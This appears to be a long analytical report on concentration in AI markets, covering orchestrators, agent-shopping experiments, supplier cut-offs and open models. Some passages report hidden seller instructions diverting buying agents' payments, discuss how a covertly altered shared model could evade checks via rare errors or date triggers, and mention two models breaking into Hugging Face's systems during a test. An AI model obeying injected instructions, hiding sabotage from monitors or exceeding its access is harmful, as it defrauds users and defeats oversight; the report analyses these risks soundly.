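*Going Headless?* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) discusses firms that sell specialised AI products for fields such as law, accounting and medicine. Some founders and investors advise these firms to "go headless", which means giving up their own user interface and becoming services that general-purpose agents call. The paper describes three ways the orchestrator's owner could then gain at these firms' expense.

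One mechanism is envelopment, in which a platform that already has the users absorbs a specialised product's function. The orchestrator's owner could add its own scan reader, and the hospital might choose it even if it were slightly worse, because using it wouldn't require another contract.

The owner can also act as a gatekeeper without building anything. It can change which service the orchestrator tries first, drop a whole category of tools, or extend the connection standard in a way that suits some vendors better than others. For example, the software company Wolfram offered its tools as a ChatGPT plug-in in 2023, and OpenAI later ended the plug-in scheme.

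The third mechanism is learning from traffic. Where the terms allow it, the owner can train its own model on the requests and the vendors' answers. Many large customers forbid this, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exclude business customers' data from training by default. But the owner can still see which services are in demand, where they fail and which answers users correct. For example, even if a contract protected hospitals' scans, the owner could notice that hospitals order a lot of chest readings and often reject one vendor's. It would then know which service was worth copying, and could make its copy the default.

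*Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) adds a proposition about "intent capture", where intent means what users reveal about their goals through their requests, corrections and choices. The more of this information goes to the orchestrator instead of the vendor, the more value the orchestrator's owner can take from the vendor by ranking it lower, replacing it or absorbing its function. In the hospital example, the vendor receives 300 images and returns 300 reports, while the orchestrator also receives the deadline, the budget, the competing quotes and the manager's complaint that the reports were too long. The effect is weaker if the vendor has enough direct contact with the hospital to learn these things itself.

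Both papers are theoretical. The first presents no data, and the second offers its examples from auditing, law and medicine as illustrations, not empirical tests. The mechanisms are plausible, but neither paper estimates how often the owners of orchestrators use them or how much vendors lose.

Hydari and Muzaffar also give reasons to expect more specialised vendors, at least for some work. A hospital that once bought an all-in-one product because separate parts were hard to connect can now buy the parts separately and have an orchestrator connect them. For other services, much of the value lies in evidence, review and a professional's signature. A general model may draft a good reading of a scan, but its owner can't easily supply a radiologist to take responsibility for the reading or the records a court would ask for.

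This protects a vendor only if the vendor controls those things. EMI developed the CT scanner, but General Electric and Siemens were better placed to manufacture it, sell it to hospitals and service it. A firm that only extracts numbers from invoices has less protection, because customers can easily check its work and general models can increasingly do the same work.

### What an open protocol leaves open

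In 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI systems to connect to tools and data. An imaging vendor can describe its service once in this format, and any orchestrator that supports MCP can call it.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers how to describe a tool, call it and return the result. It usually leaves the orchestrator to decide which of two similar tools to call, how often to call it, and whether to use a product from the orchestrator's owner instead. Two orchestrators could both follow MCP fully even if one sent a vendor every chest scan and the other sent it none.

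A better specification probably couldn't remove this control, because somebody has to choose among fifty services that read scans, and the right choice depends on what the hospital needs. The protocol does make it cheaper for a vendor to serve a second orchestrator, which helps if customers use more than one.

A vendor that negotiates its own contract with the orchestrator's owner is better protected than one that only connects through an open protocol, because it can ask for notice of changes, limits on the use of its data, and a minimum term. But no contract covers everything, and the owner could keep paying the agreed share of revenue while sending the vendor fewer customers. Hydari and Muzaffar therefore advise vendors to support several orchestrators, and to keep their own relationships with customers where someone is accountable for the result.

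### How AI agents choose among suppliers

The power to rank vendors matters more if the order of the options strongly affects the choice. Researchers have tested for this effect by having language models shop in simulated markets.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a market in which some AI agents bought for customers and others sold for businesses. Each customer wanted particular dishes from a Mexican restaurant, or particular jobs from a contractor, plus one or two extras such as live music or background-checked staff. The buying agent had to find the cheapest business that met every requirement. It could search, exchange messages, receive offers and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

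The order of the search results made little difference to the stronger models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the order in which offers arrived strongly affected every model. Agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues report that responding first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although the smallest gap in their results was 4.5-fold, with GPT-4.1 choosing the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third contractor's 13.3%.

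If the offers are equally good, a customer loses nothing by taking the first one, but that choice still determines which business gets paid. In the larger market, customers do seem to have lost out. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, which may have worsened its result. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted early offers from them, but did not test this explanation separately.

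*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI agents choose products without a conversation. The agents saw eight products in two rows of four and put one in the basket. For each of eight product categories, the researchers generated 500 arrangements, shuffling the positions and randomly varying the prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels.

Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product about 4.5% of the time when the product was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. A seller whose product moved up a row could roughly double its price without losing sales when Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 was choosing, but could raise it by only about 17% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

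Labels also had large effects. For a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time, the label "Overall Pick" raised the rate to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, while "Sponsored" lowered it to 8% or 9%. Position and labels still mattered when the agents received a ranked list of data instead of a web page, which is closer to how an orchestrator would read a directory. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

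The two experiments' results on lists seem to conflict, even though both tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is probably because agents in the first experiment used the list only to decide whom to contact, while agents in the second had to buy directly from it.

All these models date from 2025 and have successors, for which the exact figures are probably different. Even a small update can change the figures. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. Sellers can therefore gain or lose customers because a developer updated a model, even if nobody intended that effect.

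An orchestrator's owner could make money from such effects without having a scan reader of its own. As a rough example, suppose the orchestrator handles 100,000 scan-reading requests a year from hospitals, a vendor earns $2 on each job before fixed costs, and the order of offers matters as much as it did for GPT-4.1 and the contractors. If the orchestrator always gets this vendor's offer first, the vendor gets 60,000 jobs and earns $120,000. If its offer always comes third, it gets 13,300 jobs and earns $26,600. A vendor that can't reach these hospitals any other way should therefore be willing to pay up to $93,400 a year to stay first, or about $1.56 of the $2 it earns on each job.

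Vendors can also influence which service the software chooses. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) cites work by Faghih and colleagues in which edits to a tool's description increased its use more than tenfold. Allouah and colleagues had an AI system rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The new description produced a clear gain in a quarter of their tests, and the largest gain was 23.6 percentage points.

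Some vendors will be dishonest. In Microsoft's simulated market, the researchers had some businesses use fake awards, false claims about competitors, or hidden instructions to the buying agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but hidden instructions often diverted all payments by GPT-4o and some smaller models. An orchestrator's owner therefore has a good reason to exclude some vendors, which makes it harder to tell when the owner is excluding honest ones for its own benefit.

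*BiasBusters* (2025), a study of how models choose between tools that do the same job, proposes that the orchestrator filter out the irrelevant tools and then pick one of the rest at random. This would remove the advantage of being listed first. But the orchestrator's owner might still set the filter, and a vendor whose tool passed it would win no extra work by making the tool cheaper or more accurate.

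### Amazon, WhatsApp and access to users

Orchestrators also need access to the places where people already shop and talk, and the companies that own those places may not want to give it.

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet whose agent can log into a customer's Amazon account and place orders. In November 2025, Amazon demanded that Perplexity keep the agent out of its store. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports that Amazon said Perplexity had broken an earlier agreement to pause this kind of shopping and had disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that Perplexity argued Amazon was trying to block Comet because AI agents don't see Amazon's ads.

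In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred the agent from Amazon, citing strong evidence that Perplexity had broken a computer-fraud law. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the ban on 4 August. It held that Perplexity's users were the ones accessing Amazon, with the agent as their tool. It also said a ban "would impair consumer choice" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). Later that month, Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported that Amazon had asked the full court to reconsider. The appeal concerned only the temporary ban, so Amazon can still pursue its lawsuit in the lower court.

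The ruling helps people who want to bring their own agent to a store. But it interprets a law against hacking, and doesn't require Amazon to make its site easy for agents to use. The case also shows that an orchestrator isn't always the stronger party, because Amazon can do without Perplexity's shoppers more easily than a shopping agent can do without Amazon.

Meta owns both WhatsApp and one of the AI assistants that people can use in it. In October 2025 it changed its terms for businesses so that, from January 2026, companies whose main product was a general-purpose AI assistant could no longer offer it through WhatsApp. A shop could still use AI to answer its customers. Meta said that chatbots strained a system designed for customer service. Meta's own assistant stayed in the app, which is why competition authorities took an interest.

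In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms while it investigated. The European Commission opened a case covering the rest of the European Economic Area the same month, and in February 2026 it told Meta that it intended to impose interim measures. Both authorities took these steps before deciding whether Meta had broken the law.

### Using several orchestrators, or owning one

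An orchestrator's owner has much less power if its users can easily switch to another. A hospital might use three orchestrators and give each job to whichever does it best, or it might build its own. This is a serious objection to treating orchestrators as a chokepoint, meaning a component that many services need, few parties control and nobody can replace quickly.

Competition between orchestrators protects their users more than it protects vendors. Suppose three orchestrators each serve a third of hospitals, and each hospital uses only one. Any hospital can threaten to switch to another. But an imaging vendor that is cut off by one orchestrator's owner loses a third of its market, however hard the three compete for hospitals. If half of that orchestrator's hospitals also use a second one and are willing to order scans through it, the vendor loses only a sixth.

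A hospital switching orchestrators needs to move both its connections to services and what the old orchestrator has learned. After a year, an orchestrator may have learned that managers like short reports and that one vendor is slow on Mondays. The open protocols that Bansal and colleagues list cover connections to tools, messages between agents and payments, but none is a standard for moving an orchestrator's memory. The hospital could keep its records and preferences in its own database and let each orchestrator read them through MCP, but that wouldn't include everything the orchestrator's owner had learned by watching the hospital work.

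The hospital's own rules may also be hard to move. Staff might have told the orchestrator to send every child's scan to a senior radiologist, or to question any bill above a certain amount. Hydari and Muzaffar call the burden of managing such scattered instructions "rule debt". If one company's product holds hundreds of them, the hospital has to find, test and rewrite them before it can leave.

An orchestrator also needs credentials that let it act in the hospital's accounts. A hospital can give these to several orchestrators, but each one that can open patient records is another possible source of a leak. The Amazon case suggests that other companies may object to an orchestrator's access even when the account holder agrees, and American law on this isn't settled.

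Standards for payment are further along. Google developed its Agent Payments Protocol with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. It uses cryptographically signed "mandates" for payments that an agent starts. OpenAI launched a rival standard in September 2025, along with a checkout inside ChatGPT for which merchants paid a small fee. By May 2026, according to Hydari and Muzaffar, OpenAI recommended that most developers send customers to an outside checkout, and only selected partners could take payment inside ChatGPT. Even an orchestrator with very many users can evidently find it hard to take over payments.

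Owning an orchestrator takes more work. *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026) lists what an organisation would need to control its own AI systems, including checks on who may see which information, memory that staff can correct and delete, limits on what agents may do without approval, and records of what happened. The design is untested, but the list seems reasonable, and it is more than a small clinic could build. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and IBM already sell many of the parts, so a hospital that owned its orchestrator might still rent much of the software, along with the model that does the planning.

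Even so, the hospital would control the choice of vendor. It could let a model plan the work and use ordinary code to assign it. The code would request a quote from every vendor that the hospital had tested, wait for all the replies, discard any vendor below a set accuracy, and pick the cheapest of the rest. A model's habit of accepting the first offer wouldn't matter, because the model wouldn't choose the vendor. This should work for chest scans, where the hospital can say in advance what it wants. It would work less well for an unusual request, where the hospital needs the model to work out which services to look for.

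## Dependence on shared models, clouds and chips

Even if a hospital writes its own code for choosing vendors, every vendor on its list may buy from the same few companies. Those companies have even fewer suppliers to choose from.

### From a chest scan to a lithography machine

Suppose a small vendor's software reads the hospital's chest scans. It adds instructions to each image and sends both to a foundation model through the model developer's API, the interface that lets one company's software call another's. The model runs in a cloud company's data centre, on chips that Nvidia probably designed. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the chips, using machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells those machines.

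| Level | Largest suppliers | What stops if they refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Anthropic 32%, OpenAI 25%, Google 20% of business API use | The scan reader, at once |
| Cloud | Amazon 30%, Microsoft 20%, Google 13% of revenue | The scan reader, until the vendor moves |
| Chip design | Nvidia, ahead of AMD, Google and others | New servers, while old ones keep running |
| Chip making | TSMC, about 70% of contract chipmakers' revenue | New chips, once stocks run out |
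| Lithography | ASML, all extreme ultraviolet machines | New factories, and later repairs to old ones |

These figures are rough. The model shares come from *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026), which dates them to April 2026. They are probably older, because they match a survey published in July 2025 by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. The cloud and chipmaking shares are estimates for the second quarter of 2025 by the research firms Synergy and TrendForce. They cover all cloud services and contract-made chips, not only those for AI.

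The model developer could stop serving this vendor in seconds. ASML can't single out a hospital, and if it stopped selling machines, patients might not notice for years. But the vendor can probably replace its model within weeks or months, whereas TSMC can't buy extreme ultraviolet machines from anyone else.

Some companies operate at several levels. Google develops models, rents out computing power and designs chips with Broadcom. Nvidia has backed both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. A vendor that keeps Anthropic's Claude as a backup for Google's Gemini may run both in Google's cloud, so it would still depend on that cloud after switching models.

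Whole countries can be in the hospital's position. Litowitz and colleagues cite an estimate that the United States hosts 50–60% of the world's AI computing. Știrile ProTV's *Europa nu are alternative la Nvidia* reports that Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, says Europe has no alternative to American chip designers. Nvidia also has no alternative to a Dutch company's machines. That gives European governments some bargaining power, but it doesn't help a European hospital that has lost its scan reader.

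A shared supplier can disrupt the services that depend on it without intending to. In June 2026 OpenAI gave notice that GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 would stop working in its API on 11 December. Customers' fine-tuned versions would stop the same day, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Moving from GPT-5 mini to OpenAI's suggested replacement raises the price from $0.25 to $1 per million input tokens and from $2 to $5 per million output tokens, though a cheaper model may be good enough for simple work. Every vendor that built on these models had to choose and test a replacement in the same six months.

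From 1 December 2026, Google instead redirects requests for the retired Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash to newer models, as TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) explains. The scan reader keeps working, but its answers may change. That could be worse for a hospital than an error message, because the change might go unnoticed.

### When the supplier also competes

The developer of the vendor's model may also sell its own scan reader. It can then win customers without changing any price, by answering the vendor's requests more slowly, limiting their length or withholding a feature. This is a form of foreclosure, which means using control over an input to weaken rivals in a market that depends on it.

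Slowing the vendor down also costs the developer money. Suppose the developer earns $1,000 a year in access fees for each hospital that uses the vendor, and $3,000 a year from each hospital that buys the developer's own scan reader. If slower access drives 100 hospitals away from the vendor, the developer loses $100,000 a year in fees. If 60 of those hospitals switch to the developer's product, it earns $180,000 from them, a net gain of $80,000. If only 20 switch, it earns $60,000, a net loss of $40,000.

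Besanson's paper turns this trade-off into a formal model. A provider sells access to its AI model and also runs an app that competes with its customers' apps. It gives its own app better access than theirs if

α × m × u × [(1 − u) + s] > p × ρ × η / q

Here α is how much of an app's quality depends on the AI model, m is the provider's profit margin on its own app, u is that app's market share, and s is the share of each rival. On the right, p is the price of access, ρ is the chance that a rival is in the market, and η measures how strongly that chance depends on q, the quality of the rival's access. The left side is what the provider's app gains from a slightly wider quality gap. The right side is the access revenue the provider loses because worse service drives rivals away.

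A provider is therefore most tempted to discriminate against rivals when the AI model matters a lot to the finished product and the provider's own app is very profitable, and least tempted when access is expensive or rivals can leave easily.

Besanson then estimates the gap for real companies, on a scale where access quality runs from 0 to 1. The gap is about 0.27 for Google (range 0.20 to 0.33) and about 0.20 for OpenAI. It is only 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer business, since most of Anthropic's revenue comes from selling access. Nobody has measured these gaps. Besanson calls the estimates a comparison of risks under stated assumptions, and several of the inputs are Besanson's own judgement.

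The figure of 0.27 for Google also doesn't seem to follow from the formula. In the paper, the gap equals the left side of the condition minus the right side, divided by a cost parameter set to 1. For Google, α is 0.80, m is 0.40 and there are 20 rivals. With 20 equal rivals, u × [(1 − u) + s] can't exceed about 0.26, whatever Google's market share. The left side is therefore at most 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.26, or about 0.08, even before subtracting the lost revenue. The condition is still useful for thinking about incentives, but I wouldn't rely on the 0.27.

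With that many rivals, s is also tiny, so nearly all of the provider's gain comes from improving its own app rather than making rivals' apps worse. If an audit found that Google's scan reader ran faster than everyone else's, that alone wouldn't show that Google had slowed anyone down.

The model's main limitation is that it assumes a single dominant provider. In the hospital example, the developer profits only if at least 34 of the 100 departing hospitals come to it. If good scan readers run on two other companies' models, many of the hospitals will probably choose those instead. The vendor could also switch to one of those models. Besanson acknowledges this and expects that software for switching between models will weaken the incentive. But he argues that a vendor can depend on one provider if it has built its product around that provider's model.

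A provider might also wait before worsening rivals' access. In a two-period version of the model, it treats rivals well until they have built their products around its AI model, then worsens their access until they are only just better off staying. A rival that tests the provider's service in the first year would find nothing wrong.

A third possibility is that a provider withholds its best model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about a dozen partners, while its other customers got the less capable Opus 4.7. Anthropic may have had a good reason, because Mythos was unusually strong at cybersecurity tasks, and Besanson accepts that restricting a dangerous model can benefit the public. But an excluded competitor would find it hard to tell whether safety or competitive advantage mattered more.

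Some evidence suggests that competition restrains this behaviour. Microsoft controls Windows and Office and was well placed to steer customers towards OpenAI, in which it had invested heavily, but since September 2025 it has added Claude to several products. Besanson found no public evidence by April 2026 that Anthropic favoured its own coding tool, Claude Code, over rivals that use the same API.

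### Windsurf, Cursor and Hugging Face

The best-known cut-offs so far were public, and both followed news about who would own the customer.

In June 2025 Anthropic sharply cut the direct access to Claude it sold to Windsurf, a maker of AI coding software. Windsurf's chief executive said he had less than five days' notice. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing capacity. The OpenAI deal collapsed, another company, Cognition, bought Windsurf in July, and Anthropic restored Windsurf's access.

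Cursor had more warning. SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and give it no new models in the meantime. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says this was the longest notice the contract allowed. OpenAI said it couldn't trust SpaceX to follow its terms of service, because Musk had admitted under oath that xAI broke them. OpenAI also had a commercial motive, which its statement doesn't mention, because it sells a coding tool that competes with Cursor.

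Cursor stood to lose little if OpenAI withdrew its models. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said the models handled about 5% of its user traffic. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* adds that customers could still have reached them with their own OpenAI accounts or through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. Anthropic promised more computing capacity to run Claude in Cursor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026).

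In the end OpenAI didn't cut Cursor off. On 12 November it extended access without setting a new deadline, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement that would give Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, the whole GPT-6 family, including the advanced Astra model. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement has stronger rules on how SpaceX may use the models and their output. Neither company published the details or the price.

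OpenAI hasn't explained the change. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats guesses from TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI. Anthropic reportedly already pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing. If that's right, SpaceX competes with Anthropic, buys its models and rents it servers, so each could hurt the other. A small imaging vendor would have no comparable leverage over its supplier.

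Developers also depend on Hugging Face, a website where they share AI models and data. It has more than 18 million users and 3 million models, and over 200,000 companies use it. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promised that it would stay open to every model builder and that customers wouldn't need Nvidia's chips to use it.

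Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before. According to Lilly's *It's Official* (2026), he has called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI. He now says he will run a neutral platform inside Nvidia. But Jensen Huang, who made the promises, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, and the deal isn't due to close until the first half of 2027, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026). Any promises that aren't in a binding agreement will depend on his successor.

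NDTV reports that the US Justice Department has asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI. Nvidia could benefit without blocking anyone, by making its own chips the default on the site or letting support for other companies' chips fall behind. Officials have also looked into whether Nvidia offered more AI chips to customers who bought its networking equipment. That would be the same tactic at a lower level, using scarce chips instead of fast access. The inquiry may not lead to a case, and it isn't evidence that Nvidia did anything wrong.

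### Changing a service that others rely on

The danger discussed so far is that a supplier refuses to serve someone or serves them badly. In *Six AI Risk/Strategy Ideas* (2019), Wei Dai pointed out a more extreme possibility, that the supplier could keep serving everyone but change what the service does.

Dai assumes Drexler is right that AI will arrive as many services. Many of these may be natural monopolies in their niches. If many high-level services use the same low-level one, whoever can alter that service could make much of the world's AI serve their own interests. Dai thinks this could give them a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so great that nobody could stop them. Several low-level services could offer this opportunity at the same time.

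This reverses the usual reading of the services model. No AI system in the hospital plans across triage, scheduling and billing, but if all three run on one foundation model, a single change to that model could alter them all on the same day. The argument takes up one paragraph of Dai's post, which doesn't estimate how likely any of this is. It depends on at least three assumptions.

Somebody must have write access, the ability to change the service. A developer's staff have it for the models the developer hosts, and an intruder might also get it. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's internal systems during a test, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia pays $16.4b for Hugging Face*. Nothing in the article suggests that they altered any of the models there, but the break-in shows that outsiders can get into a service that thousands of companies rely on. ASML has the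 strongest monopoly in the table but no write access to the scan reader, so it isn't the company best placed to change it.

The change must also go unnoticed for long enough to matter. Suppose someone alters the model to misread one scan in 10,000. A hospital that rechecks 1% of its 300 weekly scans would find an altered reading about once every 64 years. A thousand such hospitals that pooled their results would find one about every three weeks, and might well mistake the first few for ordinary errors. A change that stayed inactive until a certain date could pass every test before then.

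Finally, customers must have no quick substitute. If hospitals could switch to another company's model within an hour, the attacker would have only an hour to use its advantage. Hospitals that need three months to test a replacement must spend that time either using a model they no longer trust or doing the work by hand.

These conditions partly conflict. An attacker who wants a decisive advantage has to change a lot of important behaviour at once, which is much easier to notice than one bad scan in 10,000. The attacker could still do great damage if the first large change disabled the systems people would use to respond. Dai's scenario therefore seems most plausible where the same model runs both the services and the security software that monitors them.

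### Can services check one another?

Drexler argues that diverse AI systems can guard against dangers like this by checking one another. A corrupted scan reader would have to get its reports past a second system with different training and information. He thinks people can combine untrusted parts this way into something more trustworthy.

The argument is weakest in assuming that the models are diverse. The services architecture allows a different model to be the checker, but doesn't ensure that anyone will use one. Based on the API shares above, two vendors picked at random, in proportion to use, would use the same one of the three big model suppliers about 20% of the time. Even models from different companies may be more alike than they look.

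*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models also made similar mistakes when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

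This is a problem for a hospital that buys the two best models so that one can check the other. Suppose the scan reader and the checker are each wrong on 500 of 10,000 scans. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 25 scans. If the checker misses half of the reader's errors, both will be wrong on 250, ten times as many. The hospital can't tell from the 60% figure which case it is in, because the figure covers only questions that both models got wrong.

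If someone at OpenAI secretly sabotaged its model, Google's model wouldn't change with it. Google's model could still catch the sabotage even if the two share many unintentional mistakes, perhaps because they learned from similar text. The evidence on correlated errors therefore weakens Drexler's reply to Dai less than it first appears to. It does more damage to the hope that cross-checking will catch unintentional flaws.

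A deliberate change could still spread if one company trains its model on another's output. Musk admitted in court that xAI had done this with OpenAI's models. Different companies also build products on the same downloaded model. Cursor, for example, built on one from the Chinese developer Moonshot. A hospital may not know that its scan reader and its checker are related in one of these ways, because vendors don't have to tell it.

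Hospitals also have little reason to choose a different scan reader from the one other hospitals use. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models a simpler case, in which firms compete to hire from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. Each may do best by using the algorithm, yet they can all end up with worse hires than if none of them had used it, because they lose the benefit of independent opinions. The same could happen with scan readers. If every hospital buys the most accurate one, a patient who goes elsewhere for a second opinion may get the same reader's opinion again. A hospital that chose a different but slightly less accurate reader would help that patient, but its own patients' scans would be read less accurately.

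## Open models, falling prices and switching as limits on concentration

A supplier has power over a hospital only while the hospital would struggle to replace it. Many people who follow the AI industry think this period is short and getting shorter.

Suppose the developer of the model behind the scan reader doubles its price. The scan reader's vendor can switch to one of two other large developers. It can also use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and either run it on its own computers or pay a hosting company to run it. If no open model reads scans well enough today, one may within a year, partly because its developer can train it on the expensive model's answers. All these models use similar software interfaces, so the vendor can try a new one by changing a line of code.

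In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economist Brad DeLong argues that if the top model's edge on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has really shrunk from 26% to 6%, AI models are becoming a commodity, which he thinks rules out a single winner. Epoch AI computes the index from more than 50 benchmarks. The percentages don't mean much, because the index has no natural zero. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving two models scores of 130 and 150, and if it had chosen 30 and 50, the same gaps would look much larger in per cent. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) gives better support for DeLong's conclusion. It reports that two open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic's revenue to over $65 billion a year.

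### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the world's best model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. This test is generous to open models, because it counts one as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations of the index on random resamples of the benchmark scores. When Epoch AI required the open model's actual ECI score to be higher, the lag was six months.

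Six months is probably closer to the truth. The average gap was 8 points, and Epoch AI finds that the best score rises by about 14 points a year, so that gap is nearly seven months of progress.

Even six months may understate the lag, because developers can tune a model to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public and private benchmarks and estimates that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. Some of the difference may come from hosting companies that run open models badly. Tests of hacking ability give results in the same range. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open models. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put it at six to seven. None of these comparisons can include a model that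 a closed developer keeps to itself.

Open models trailing closed ones by six months hardly matters for a stable task. Once an open model can code a hospital's invoices well enough, the hospital has a fallback that no supplier can take away, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

The lag matters much more when customers use AI against one another. A trading firm with last winter's model, even a very good one, may lose money to a firm with this summer's. This is partly true of hacking, where the other side's speed also matters. Researchers at Epoch AI had GLM 5.3 study security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but hadn't yet reached users. For six releases, it turned the fixes into working one-click attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. Because the updates were slow, the attacker didn't need the newest model. A defender may need the newest model if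 the attacker has it, and would then have only a few suppliers to choose from.

### Who publishes the weights

The average lag depends on a few companies' decisions. On 15 July 2026, the highest-scoring open-weight model in Epoch AI's table was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, with 152.0. The best closed models had passed that score eight months earlier. On 16 July, Moonshot, another Chinese developer, announced Kimi K3, which scored 157.3. Closed models had passed that score only in March, so the lag fell to a little over four months. If Moonshot had sold access to Kimi K3 only through its own servers, the lag would have kept growing past eight months.

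Some developers have changed their minds about releasing open models. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", and Meta made its Llama models widely available through 2025. Its next flagship, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 without downloadable weights, although Meta said it planned to open later versions eventually. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports signs that Alibaba is also moving towards closed releases. Baidu went the other way and opened its ERNIE 4.5 model, citing the success of DeepSeek's open model R1.

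Publishing a model's weights can make commercial sense. Alibaba charges companies to run its Qwen models on its cloud, and Xu and colleagues cite a count of more than 150,000 Qwen derivatives published on Hugging Face. In July 2026 a coalition of developers, cloud firms and open-source organisations argued that open weights strengthen competition and help customers avoid lock-in. But a company that publishes its model to win customers may stop publishing once it has them. The old weights would still work, but if every sponsor stopped at once, open models would fall another month behind each month.

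A hospital that downloads a model also needs hardware to run it on. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). At one byte per parameter, storing them would take at least 15 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, keeping 16 of them running costs about $420,000 a year, which few hospitals would pay for a backup.

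Most organisations that choose an open model would use a hosting company. Several hosts often offer the same open model, so a hospital can switch hosts without having to learn how a new model behaves. That is easier than moving between closed models. But hosts also need chips and data centres, and many probably depend on the same chip designer.

Smaller models offer more independence. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models' performance within a year. Such a model probably gives a small clinic more power to refuse than Kimi K3 does, at least for routine work.

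### Training on a rival's answers

Open developers have stayed this close with far less money. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI.

One way to make up for this is distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers. Passing on much of DeepSeek-R1's ability to other models took only about 4 billion tokens. At $25 per million tokens, that would cost $100,000, compared with billions of dollars for a new frontier model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion tokens.

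The copy is usually worse, especially if it is much smaller. R1 scored 79.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 71.5% on graduate-level science questions. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers scored 72.6% and 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% and 33.8%.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the computing a developer needs by several times, but less than tenfold. It acknowledges that the evidence is patchy, because the savings vary a lot between benchmarks. Other shortcuts help small developers less because large developers can use them too. If a small developer and one with ten times its computing copy each other's research ideas, both become more efficient and the tenfold gap remains.

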